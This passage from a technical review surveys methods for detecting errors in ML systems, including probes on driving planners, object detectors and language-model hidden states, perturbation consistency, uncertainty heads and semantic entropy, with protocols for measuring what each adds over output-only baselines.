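Gollakota and colleagues distinguish heads that receive only the predictor's output, heads that also receive its input, and heads that receive features as well. Features from the predictor's own backbone add no information beyond the input, since the backbone computed them from it. A large enough head could compute them itself, so they help a small head by saving computation. Outside sources can add information that the input lacks. For example, a hospital might have a patient's history as well as the X-ray that the model received, and even a model that makes the best possible use of the X-ray can be miscalibrated for patients with a particular history.

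Which subgroups matter therefore depends on the head. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the related point that, for multicalibration in general, the choice of subgroups depends on the data and computing power available.

Gollakota and colleagues used two tables of bank data, one about credit defaults and one about marketing calls, to test heads that received both the input and the output. The heads' advantage was larger for models with a larger calibration error in their worst subgroup. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated.

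Rabanser and Papernot trained heads on the 512 features of an image classifier, using held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the head's advantage hardly grew as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of images of 196 car models, it grew clearly for a single classifier but not for an ensemble of five. These results measure the change since the first round of training, not the size of the final advantage. They also fit poorly with the results of Corbière and colleagues, whose head improved average precision more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

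### The test protocol

The theorem does not show whether a particular head will help, so an engineer has to measure the head's incremental value, which is how much error detection improves when the head is added to a strong output-only baseline. This baseline is a detector that uses the inputs, outputs and output probabilities but no internal features. Two audits, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) and *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), set out similar procedures, which together give six steps.

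1. Define failure and label a set of outputs accordingly.
2. Build the output-only baseline from everything the monitor could see without internal access, combined in one model.
3. Check that the baseline is about as good as each of its parts. Li and colleagues allowed it to fall at most 0.02 in AUROC below any of them.
4. Train a detector on the indicator alone, and another on the baseline's information plus the indicator. Keep the data splits and the type of learner the same.
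5. Report the scores of the baseline, the indicator and the combination, with a confidence interval for the difference between the combination and the baseline. Resample whole scenes or prompts, and score both detectors on the same samples.
6. Repeat the comparison with other definitions of failure and other ways of reading the indicator.

The choice of baseline inputs can decide whether internal features appear to help. Advani and colleagues predicted when a driving planner's path would either stray from a human driver's or cause a collision. A detector that used the planner's internal features had an AUROC of 0.844. A baseline that used the car's state and navigation command had 0.753, and one that used the planned path and command had 0.815, so the internal features would have looked valuable against either. A baseline that used the state, command and path together had 0.900, higher than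 the detector.

The fourth step matters because an indicator that performs worse than the baseline can still improve it, while one that performs better may add little. One way to combine the indicator with the baseline is stacking. Li and colleagues trained a small model on each kind of information, then a second-level model on the scores. Their combination added only one number per response to the baseline, which limits overfitting. The risk is greater when hundreds of raw features are added to a baseline with a few dozen inputs.

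### Driving: no clear gain from internal features

Advani and colleagues audited two driving systems with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the features of a frozen model. One system, LaneSegNet, maps the lanes from seven cameras. They counted it as failing when the lanes it found were on average more than 0.5 metres from the true ones. The baseline used 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature.

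VAD is one of the planners Xiong and colleagues also studied. Its baseline used only 24 numbers, which give the car's state, the navigation command and six points on the planned path. The table shows the AUROC for several definitions of failure.

| System and failure | Internal features | Baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes more than 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
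| VAD: final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features predict failure well in every row, but the baseline does better, and adding the features to it gives no statistically clear gain. For LaneSegNet the change was −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Stacking gave +0.0069, with an interval from −0.0021 to 0.0151, so a gain of about one and a half points remains possible. The practical effect would be small. After discarding the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78% with the stacked monitor and 32.86% with the baseline.

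The comparison for VAD may look unfair because the baseline is given the planned path, which is used to calculate the distance from the human driver's path. Advani and colleagues therefore included failures that depend on information the baseline lacks. Identifying contact with the road boundary requires a map, but the baseline still did better on these failures. For plans that come within a metre of another road user, the two detectors were about equal, at 0.705 for the internal features and 0.703 for the baseline.

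Pooling turns with straight roads can also make a detector of heading errors look good. The navigation command alone had an AUROC of 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every detector was close to chance.

These probes were small, and several of them read features averaged over the whole image. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that a larger monitor might extract more. They tested only on recorded drives, and their definition for LaneSegNet excludes lanes the model missed.

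### Object detection: a gain where the output has no confidence of its own

Internal features did help in a study of object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, compared an estimator that used a detector's outputs and each box's position and size with one that also used internal features. Adding internal features improved error detection, measured by a version of average precision, in 15 of 16 conditions. The conditions combined two data sets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training.

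The gain depended on the kind of error. Internal features helped in all 16 conditions with badly placed boxes, duplicate boxes and boxes around empty background, but in only two with wrong class names. A likely reason is that the detector already outputs a probability for each class, but not a probability that a box is in the right place. Part of the gain for duplicates might disappear with a baseline that compares each box with its neighbours, as the LaneSegNet baseline does with lanes.

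Although ranking improved, the combined estimator's Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) improved in only four of the 16 conditions. A team that needs calibrated risks would have to recalibrate the estimator.

### Language models: a small gain or a larger one, depending on the baseline

Li and colleagues tested hidden states, the activation vectors that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024, on two computer security tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue identifier. A response is wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

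The baseline combined the answer, its length and format, its full text or the text of the chosen option, the prompt, and signals from the generation process, including token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The hidden states came from a layer 70% of the way through the model.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
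| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006–0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014–0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189–0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447–0.0751) |

Hidden states detect errors much better in the recall task than in multiple choice, but they add much less to the baseline in recall because the baseline is already nearly perfect. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, and the training and test sets share identifiers, so a detector can memorise which ones are false. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826.

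The gains look more alike when measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Hidden states close 14% of that gap for both models in the recall task. In multiple choice, they close 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Much of the difference in gains between the tasks therefore comes from how far the baseline is from a perfect score.

Part of Llama's larger gain from hidden states came from information already in its written response. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama also wrote an explanation, and the multiple-choice baseline used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, Llama's baseline score rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and its gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen's gain barely changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

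A weak baseline can inflate the gain from adding hidden states. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated answers from the detectors with and without hidden states, the gain grew, but the combined detector performed worse. Reporting only the gain would hide that drop in performance.

The result also depends on the choice of learner. Qwen's hidden states added 0.0289 in multiple choice with logistic regression, but only 0.0045 with a small neural network, and the interval for the latter included zero. A null result from one learner is therefore weak evidence that the features contain nothing new. This applies to the driving audit too, which relied on small neural networks, although it tested several ways of combining the scores.

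*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a difference of similar size in predicting whether a language model will revise its answer. A probe had an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.901 for a combination of behavioural signals. But a model can revise a correct answer or keep a wrong one, so these scores do not measure error detection.

### Perturbation: no gain on clean images, but a gain under noise

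Another possible indicator is whether the main output stays the same under small changes to the input. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) measures this by changing each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly. The consistency score is higher when more of the changes leave the predicted class the same, and lower when they shift the confidence more.

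On clean images, the score was worse than the top probability at detecting errors in all 16 combinations of frozen convolutional network and data set. Its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability, a difference of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The computation took 8 to 15 times as long. Adding the share of unchanged predictions to a detector that already used the classifier's confidence changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

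The reason lies in the classifier's raw class scores, from which it computes its probabilities. Call the gap between the highest score and the next the margin. If the two highest scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and a change to the image can alter the predicted class in favour of the runner-up only if it closes that gap. In general, the predicted class can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the vector of score changes)

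The original output already contains the margin, so a perturbation can add information only if the scores of wrong predictions move further than those of correct predictions with a similar margin. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found that how far the scores moved separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

On the four kinds of noise in a standard set of 19 image corruptions, however, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The classifiers were also most overconfident on noisy images, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, adding consistency to confidence tended to help more when the classifiers were more overconfident (a rank correlation of 0.88).

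Blur was the most useful single change under noise, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Two noisy images can have the same margin even though the classifier responds to the object in one and to the noise in the other. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it is more likely to change the prediction for the second image. As in the day and night example, outputs with equal confidence have different error rates, and the monitor can observe something that distinguishes them. Overconfidence that was equal on every image would not give the monitor this advantage, because it would not change the ranking.

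The largest gains required fitting the combined detector on labelled images with the same corruption. On noise, the average gain was 0.13 with such images, but only 0.009 when Kalita and Singh fitted the detector on clean images.

An adversarial attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range made the classifier confident in the wrong class. As a result, the top probability separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, below chance, while the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, the consistency score also detected errors better than the top probability did (0.87 compared with 0.32).

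An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for changes that mislead the classifier and survive the six perturbations. In a test with a budget of 4/255, these attacks lowered the detection AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of them changed the predicted class, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

On clean images, averaging the predictions from repeated runs works better than scoring their consistency. On one group of networks, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the top probability and 0.904 for the consistency score. Averaging can improve the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas the consistency score only measures how much the predictions change between copies.

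### Earlier benchmarks of confidence scores

These audits agree with an earlier benchmark, FD-Shifts. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observed that four research communities were developing scores to detect classifier failures but seldom compared them with one another. Some tested their scores only on familiar data, while others tested whether a score could detect unfamiliar inputs, even those the classifier handled correctly.

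The benchmark compares how well such scores find the classifier's errors on data that include tissue samples, wildlife photographs, corrupted images and images of classes absent from training. The top probability was the best score overall, ahead of alternatives that included the true-class-probability head of Corbière and colleagues. This is direct evidence that a trained head's gains on familiar data may not carry over to a wider range of conditions.

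Jaeger and colleagues also object to comparing monitors by AUROC when training the monitor also changes the classifier. If joint training makes the classifier worse, it may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. They propose using the area under the risk–coverage curve instead. This is the error rate among the outputs that remain after the least confident are discarded, averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better, and a less accurate classifier counts against the method.

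Suppose a classifier makes one error in four outputs. If the error has the lowest confidence, the error rates when retaining the one, two, three and four most confident outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, with an average of 6%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, with an average of 52%. A single confident error can dominate this average. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which builds on FD-Shifts, multiplies each error rate by the share of outputs retained before averaging. This reduces the 52% to 25% and leaves the 6% unchanged.

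*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reported a similar result. None of the more advanced scores, including those that used intermediate features, consistently beat the top probability across data sets.

### When a redundant head is still useful

An indicator that adds nothing to the baseline may still be worth using if it takes less compute. The language-model baseline needs several answers to each question, whereas a probe can use hidden states from a single run. On multiple-choice questions, the hidden states alone did better than the whole baseline for both models. A team that can run only one of the two might reasonably choose the probe, although Li and colleagues did not compare how much compute each needs.

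An indicator may also be available before the main output is complete. This saves little time for a planner that completes its path in a fraction of a second, but an agent may work for hours, and a warning halfway through could save much of that work. For a fair comparison, an early warning should be compared with a baseline that uses only the outputs available at that moment. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early warnings can be weak for language-model agents.

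Some main outputs have no confidence score of their own, so a head has nothing to duplicate. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images and has a head that predicts how well each outline fits. AlphaFold's pLDDT similarly predicts the accuracy of atom positions. A head can also help a team that uses another company's miscalibrated model and cannot retrain it.

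When an indicator is redundant, the margin can replace it and save computation. Since the margin largely determines whether a small perturbation changes the predicted class, Kalita and Singh use it to certify that an image's class is stable without perturbing the image. To set the threshold, they apply six perturbations to a set of unlabelled images, record the largest score change for each image, multiply it by √2 and take roughly the 95th percentile. A new image receives a certificate if its margin is above this threshold. If the new images resemble the calibration set, at most 5% of all images will receive a certificate and still change class under one of the six perturbations. In their tests the share never exceeded 0.3%. The certificates covered 23% of images, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the others.

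## Reading error signals from a language model's hidden states

A language model's errors are harder to define than a classifier's because its main output is a sequence of tokens. Several differently worded answers can all be right, a long answer can mix true and false claims, and many tokens, such as "the", don't affect whether the answer is true. Correctness also depends on the question, since "It is in Paris" may be right after one prompt and wrong after another. Engineers usually train the extra head after the language model is finished, using the frozen model's internal activations as input.

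### Building a probe

The simplest such head is a linear probe. It multiplies the hidden state h by a vector of fitted weights w, adds a constant b and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Building one takes five steps.

1. Generate answers. The model to be monitored should write the answers itself. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, warn that artificial errors differ from those a model really makes, which biases a detector trained on them.
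2. Grade them. Exact matching works for numbers and multiple choice. For free text, researchers measure the word overlap with a reference answer or ask another language model to grade. The grading can go wrong in unexpected ways. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that only 60.6% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct when the limit was 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would mostly have learned which answers run out of space.
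3. Choose the token and layer. Common choices are the hidden state at the last token and the average over all tokens of the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a probe's AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.898 at 85%. They avoid the final layers, which mostly serve to predict the next token.
4. Fit the weights. One of their probes receives 49,164 numbers per answer, but their datasets contain only 499 to 1,634 answers, so the fit needs a strong penalty on large weights. Answers to one question, like frames from one drive, must stay in the same part of the data. Kirin reports that separating them inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.
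5. Calibrate the scores, as for any error-predicting head.

When testing for incremental value, compressing hidden states and output features together can hide what the output features contribute. Kirin first compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of output features before fitting the probe. The output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe scored the same as one without them. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the output features solved the problem.

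### Information that the model has but does not use

A language model computes its output from its hidden states, so those states contain at least as much information about the right answer as the output does. Formally, I(V; H) ≥ I(V; Y), where I is mutual information, V the right answer, H the hidden state and Y the output. A probe on the hidden states can predict the right answer more accurately than the output does when the model fails to use some of this information.

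*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which this happens. The prompt assigns a word to one name, such as "apple" to KEY1, and another word to a second name. Filler text with many decoys follows each assignment, and the model then has to give the value of KEY1. In a harder version, the prompt assigns three words to the same name in turn, and the model has to give the first. The right answer is always in the prompt and is one of about 50 possible words.

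For trials in which Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word from a list, a linear probe was trained on the model's final-layer hidden states to recover the right word. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

| Task | Length of each filler (tokens) | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model chose a wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two names | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
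| One name, three words | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One name, three words | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% is the best of the four results, and it covers only 64% of the model's errors in that condition. In the other 36%, the model's answer was not on the list. The probe therefore recovered the right word in about 47% of all errors in that condition.

The model was capable of the two-name task. With 1,024 tokens of filler, its score rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 when Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. They also copied internal activations from successful runs into failed ones and found that late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feed-forward layers tended to replace it with a wrong one.

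A monitor could compare such a probe's word with the model's and raise an alarm when they differ. However, Karim and colleagues trained the probe only on errors, and a monitor would have to run on all outputs because the errors are not known in advance. The monitor would also need a short list of possible answers. Some of this information may be available from the output probabilities without a probe, because the final hidden state directly determines them. In a similar run, the right word's raw score was on average only 1.8 below that of the best wrong word, which makes it about one sixth as probable. A baseline that uses the model's second and third most probable words might therefore detect some of the same errors.

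### Judging one claim at a time

A linear probe usually gives one score to a whole answer. The uncertainty head of Shelmanov and colleagues scores each claim separately, so it can flag a false date in an otherwise correct biography. It does not use hidden states. Its inputs are the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens and the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the current one. Each layer has many sets of these weights, one for each of its attention heads. (Attention heads are parts of the backbone, not output heads.)

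For each token, the uncertainty head receives the attention weights for the few tokens before it. The head marks the tokens that belong to the claim being checked and passes the sequence through a small transformer. It then averages the results over the claim's tokens and outputs a probability that the claim is false.

To train the prediction head, Shelmanov and colleagues had the language model Mistral 7B write biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o then split the texts into claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or too general to judge. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. The table gives the average precision for finding false claims in biographies and in texts on subjects not in the training data.

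| | Biographies | Cities | Films | Books | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Best score computed from output probabilities | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Small network on hidden states | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The choice of inputs explains part of the lead. On validation biographies, the same architecture reached 0.642 with attention and probabilities, 0.582 with hidden states alone and 0.589 with all three. Adding hidden states hurt performance because the head then began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas a head that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

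The head has about ten million parameters and adds 5% to the running time, not counting the time needed to split the answer into claims. Its main weakness is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims. If GPT-4o is wrong about a subject, the head can learn the same mistake and the test will not reveal it.

In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) reused the design for two Persian medical models. They generated answers to 1,600 questions in Persian and had another language model grade more than 50,000 claims per medical model, about 18% of which were false. To compensate for the imbalance, they gave false claims more than four times the normal weight. The two heads had almost equal AUROCs, 0.785 and 0.781. At their default thresholds, however, one caught 58% of the false claims, and 45% of the claims it flagged were false. The other caught 81%, but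 only 30% of the claims it flagged were false. Ghassabi and colleagues attribute the difference to when training happened to stop, and recommend choosing the threshold according to how many claims people can review. The test covered only 50 answers per model, so small differences mean little.

### What attention and dispersion reveal

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* gives an example of how attention can reveal an error.

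In an example from a 2025 paper, Llama-3.1 8B answered "falcon" when asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One attention head in the 29th layer normally gave a high weight to the preceding token, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Shelmanov and colleagues also found that the attention weights of most heads had almost no correlation with false claims, while those of a few heads had a moderate correlation. The correlation was strongest for attention to the immediately preceding token.

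van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, reduces each attention head to one number that measures how concentrated its weights are. If the weights P are spread over T tokens and have entropy H(P), the number is their divergence from a uniform distribution:

D = log T − H(P)

With eight tokens, D is 0 if all the weights are equal, 1.39 if two tokens share all the weight equally, and 2.08 if one token has all of it. The method averages D over the answer's tokens and feeds the averages for all attention heads into a linear probe.

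Extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones, although one might expect a model that lacks the answer to spread its attention widely. The probe therefore has to learn from labelled answers how to interpret each attention head. No small group of heads is essential to the probe. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights raised its AUROC on trivia questions from 0.858 to 0.872.

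For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, van Dijk reports AUROCs of about 0.84 on trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics. On Llama-3.2-3B, a hidden-state probe did slightly better on trivia (0.850 versus 0.835) and worse on questions about common misconceptions (0.823 versus 0.906). These comparisons are rough because the figures for the other methods come from other papers, and the misconceptions test used only 216 questions.

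Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how much a token's hidden state varies from layer to layer. They compute three numbers for each token:

- the generalised variance, the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states across layers, which measures the volume over which they spread;
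- the circular variance, which measures how much their direction changes;
- the entropy of the probabilities for the next token.

The circular variance is computed by scaling the hidden state at every layer to length 1, averaging these vectors and subtracting the length of the average from 1. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 if half point in one direction and half in another at right angles to it.

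A small transformer receives these numbers for every token in order, together with a compressed version of the hidden states. Keeping the order matters because an error can appear as a brief spike. For example, when a model wrote that Praia is a city in Portugal, the generalised variance jumped at "Portugal", and an average over the sentence would have hidden the jump.

The method's AUROC averaged 0.795 across three models and all their datasets, compared with 0.764 for the best earlier method, a probe that uses attention weights and token probabilities. In a test on one model, the three numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.763, about the same as the full hidden states (0.755), and lost less accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. The method gave usable results with only 128 labelled answers.

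The signal is sometimes missing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, all 15 methods that Srey and colleagues tried on the smallest model had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53. On a model with 8 billion parameters, their own method reached 0.64.

### Predicting how much sampled answers would vary

A probe can be trained without graded answers. If a model gives answers with different meanings when asked the same question several times, it is more likely to be wrong. Semantic entropy measures this variation but requires many answers to each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

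During training, the engineer samples several answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the result is 1.03. If all ten mean the same, it is 0. A threshold then divides the questions into high and low entropy, and the probe learns to predict the class. Nobody has to know the right answers, so training data are easy to collect, and at run time the probe needs only one pass through the model. It can even use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

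A probe trained to predict a substitute for correctness, such as entropy, misses the errors that the substitute misses. Ghassabi and colleagues asked a medical model, Med-Gemma, the same 168 exam questions five times. It chose the same option for each question every time, but only 37.5% of its answers were right. Because the entropy was zero for every question, a probe trained to predict it would have had no variation to learn from.

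Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested semantic entropy probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on five datasets and 0.67 on a sixth. On the sixth, probes trained on graded answers reached 0.91, a large enough improvement to justify the work of grading answers, at least for that dataset.

### Before the model has answered

Before the model starts to write, a head can also estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. As Kirin notes, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can be trained to make this estimate. It is useful for deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model or a person. But because the head's only input is the question, it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. The difficulty-based predictors for agents have the same limitation.

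The question alone can still help predict whether the answer is correct. When van Dijk used attention only from the prompt, the probe predicted the correctness of trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for attention from the answer.

Many models write out their reasoning between these two points, before they answer. Kirin studied this reasoning in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles in which the model had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

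An earlier version of the experiment used all the text before the final answer line. Kirin found that 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe might only have been checking an answer already in the text. The new version uses the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes responses that state an answer within them. Of the 412 test answers, 45 were wrong.

| Predictor | AUROC |
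|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the prompt and the same 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) on the same text | 0.770 |

The hidden-state probe clearly beat the simple text classifier but not the stronger one, so much of the information about errors may be in the visible text. But the stronger classifier was unreliable. When Kirin graded the first final answer in each response instead of the last, the stronger classifier's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

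Question difficulty explains much of the probe's success. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, a baseline combining token probabilities with six facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681. Hidden states alone had 0.683, and adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline is demanding because one of the six facts is which option is correct, information a monitor would not have.

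To control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, but the word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. The probe and the classifier both seem to detect responses that will soon end in a wrong answer. In a set of 237 pairs, the probe gave the right answer the better score 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and 52% of the time when it did not. On school mathematics, it did so in only 53% of pairs, which is compatible with chance.

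The practical benefit was small. Once the model had finished four answers to each question, adding the early probe to a baseline that used the agreement among those answers made no measurable difference. Kirin also used a probe after 80 tokens to choose which two of six partial answers the model should finish. The final answer was correct on 45.6% of puzzles, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three answers and the same probe chose one. The interval for the difference included zero, and early selection used more tokens in total (868 per puzzle compared with 814).

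### Intermediate layers and heads that predict further ahead

Applying a model's output layer to the hidden state of an intermediate layer gives an early prediction of the next token. Some models use these predictions to decide when to stop computing, which is called early exit. Disagreement between the early and final predictions could serve as an error signal that needs no extra head.

The few available results are weak. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DoLa, a method that compares the token scores of early and late layers, and found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62 on six datasets. When Shelmanov and colleagues gave their uncertainty head inputs that included each token's rank at every layer, its average precision was 0.588, compared with 0.642 when they gave it attention and probabilities.

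An early layer may contain too little information to check a later one. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, a task where chance accuracy was 28%. At the eighth layer, the probe was right 40% of the time on the model's first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third.

Multi-token prediction heads, which predict tokens beyond the next one, resemble the auxiliary heads of vision systems more closely. Almost no published work seems to test them as error signals. A monitor could compare their predictions with the tokens the model later writes, but those tokens may be wrong.

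### Benchmarks that give away the answer

A detector can score well at spotting false answers because of how the dataset was built. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording.

The control is a score that compares the wording of an answer with that of the reference answer and does not use the model. The table shows the AUROC of this control and of two hidden-state probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One probe uses a single layer at the last token, and the other uses the differences between four layers.

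| Dataset | Answers in the prompt | Text comparison | One-layer probe | Layer-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal (court cases) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on supplied texts) | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

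The layer-difference probe's AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval is less impressive given that comparing the texts gives 0.98. This alone does not prove that the probe relied on wording, because the text comparison has access to the reference answer. Stronger evidence is that the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

HaluBench provides the best evidence for the probes. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.88 across 12 models, while a method that compares ten sampled answers scored 0.56. But the text comparison scored 0.77 even though the prompts contain no answers, so the probes' real advantage is smaller than their scores suggest.

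On RAGTruth, where experts labelled answers that a model had written from supplied texts, both probes performed at chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method did significantly better than chance on this dataset. They do not explain the exception in their results table, a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.78.

The studies of uncertainty heads, attention and dispersion are less affected by this problem because the models wrote or chose their own answers, but their main comparisons do not include a trained classifier that is given only the question and the answer. Kirin's experiment included such a classifier, which matched the probe on the original labels, so some of the other methods' success may also come from information in the text.

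## Using repeated and related answers to find a language model's errors

Many teams use language models through a company's API that doesn't expose hidden states, so they cannot train a probe. They can use a second prompt in place of an auxiliary head, because a language model performs many tasks through one output. They can have the model answer the question again, judge its earlier answer, or answer a related question. A monitor then looks for disagreement between the responses. Since the same network produces all the responses, the monitor will miss any error that the network repeats.

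### Asking the same question several times

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens with exactly the probabilities it computed. Repeated runs at a temperature above 0 can therefore give different answers to the same question.

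Self-consistency was first used to solve reasoning problems by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Error detectors also sample several answers, but treat disagreement among them as a sign that the answer is wrong. Counting matching strings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers' meanings instead.

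1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. One further answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, serves as the main output.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

This is the semantic entropy that probes can learn to predict, except that Farquhar and colleagues use each group's probability in the formula instead of its share of the samples. They estimate that probability by adding up the model's length-adjusted probabilities for the answers in the group and dividing by the total for all groups. If the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, the shares work about as well.

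Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Using shares, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

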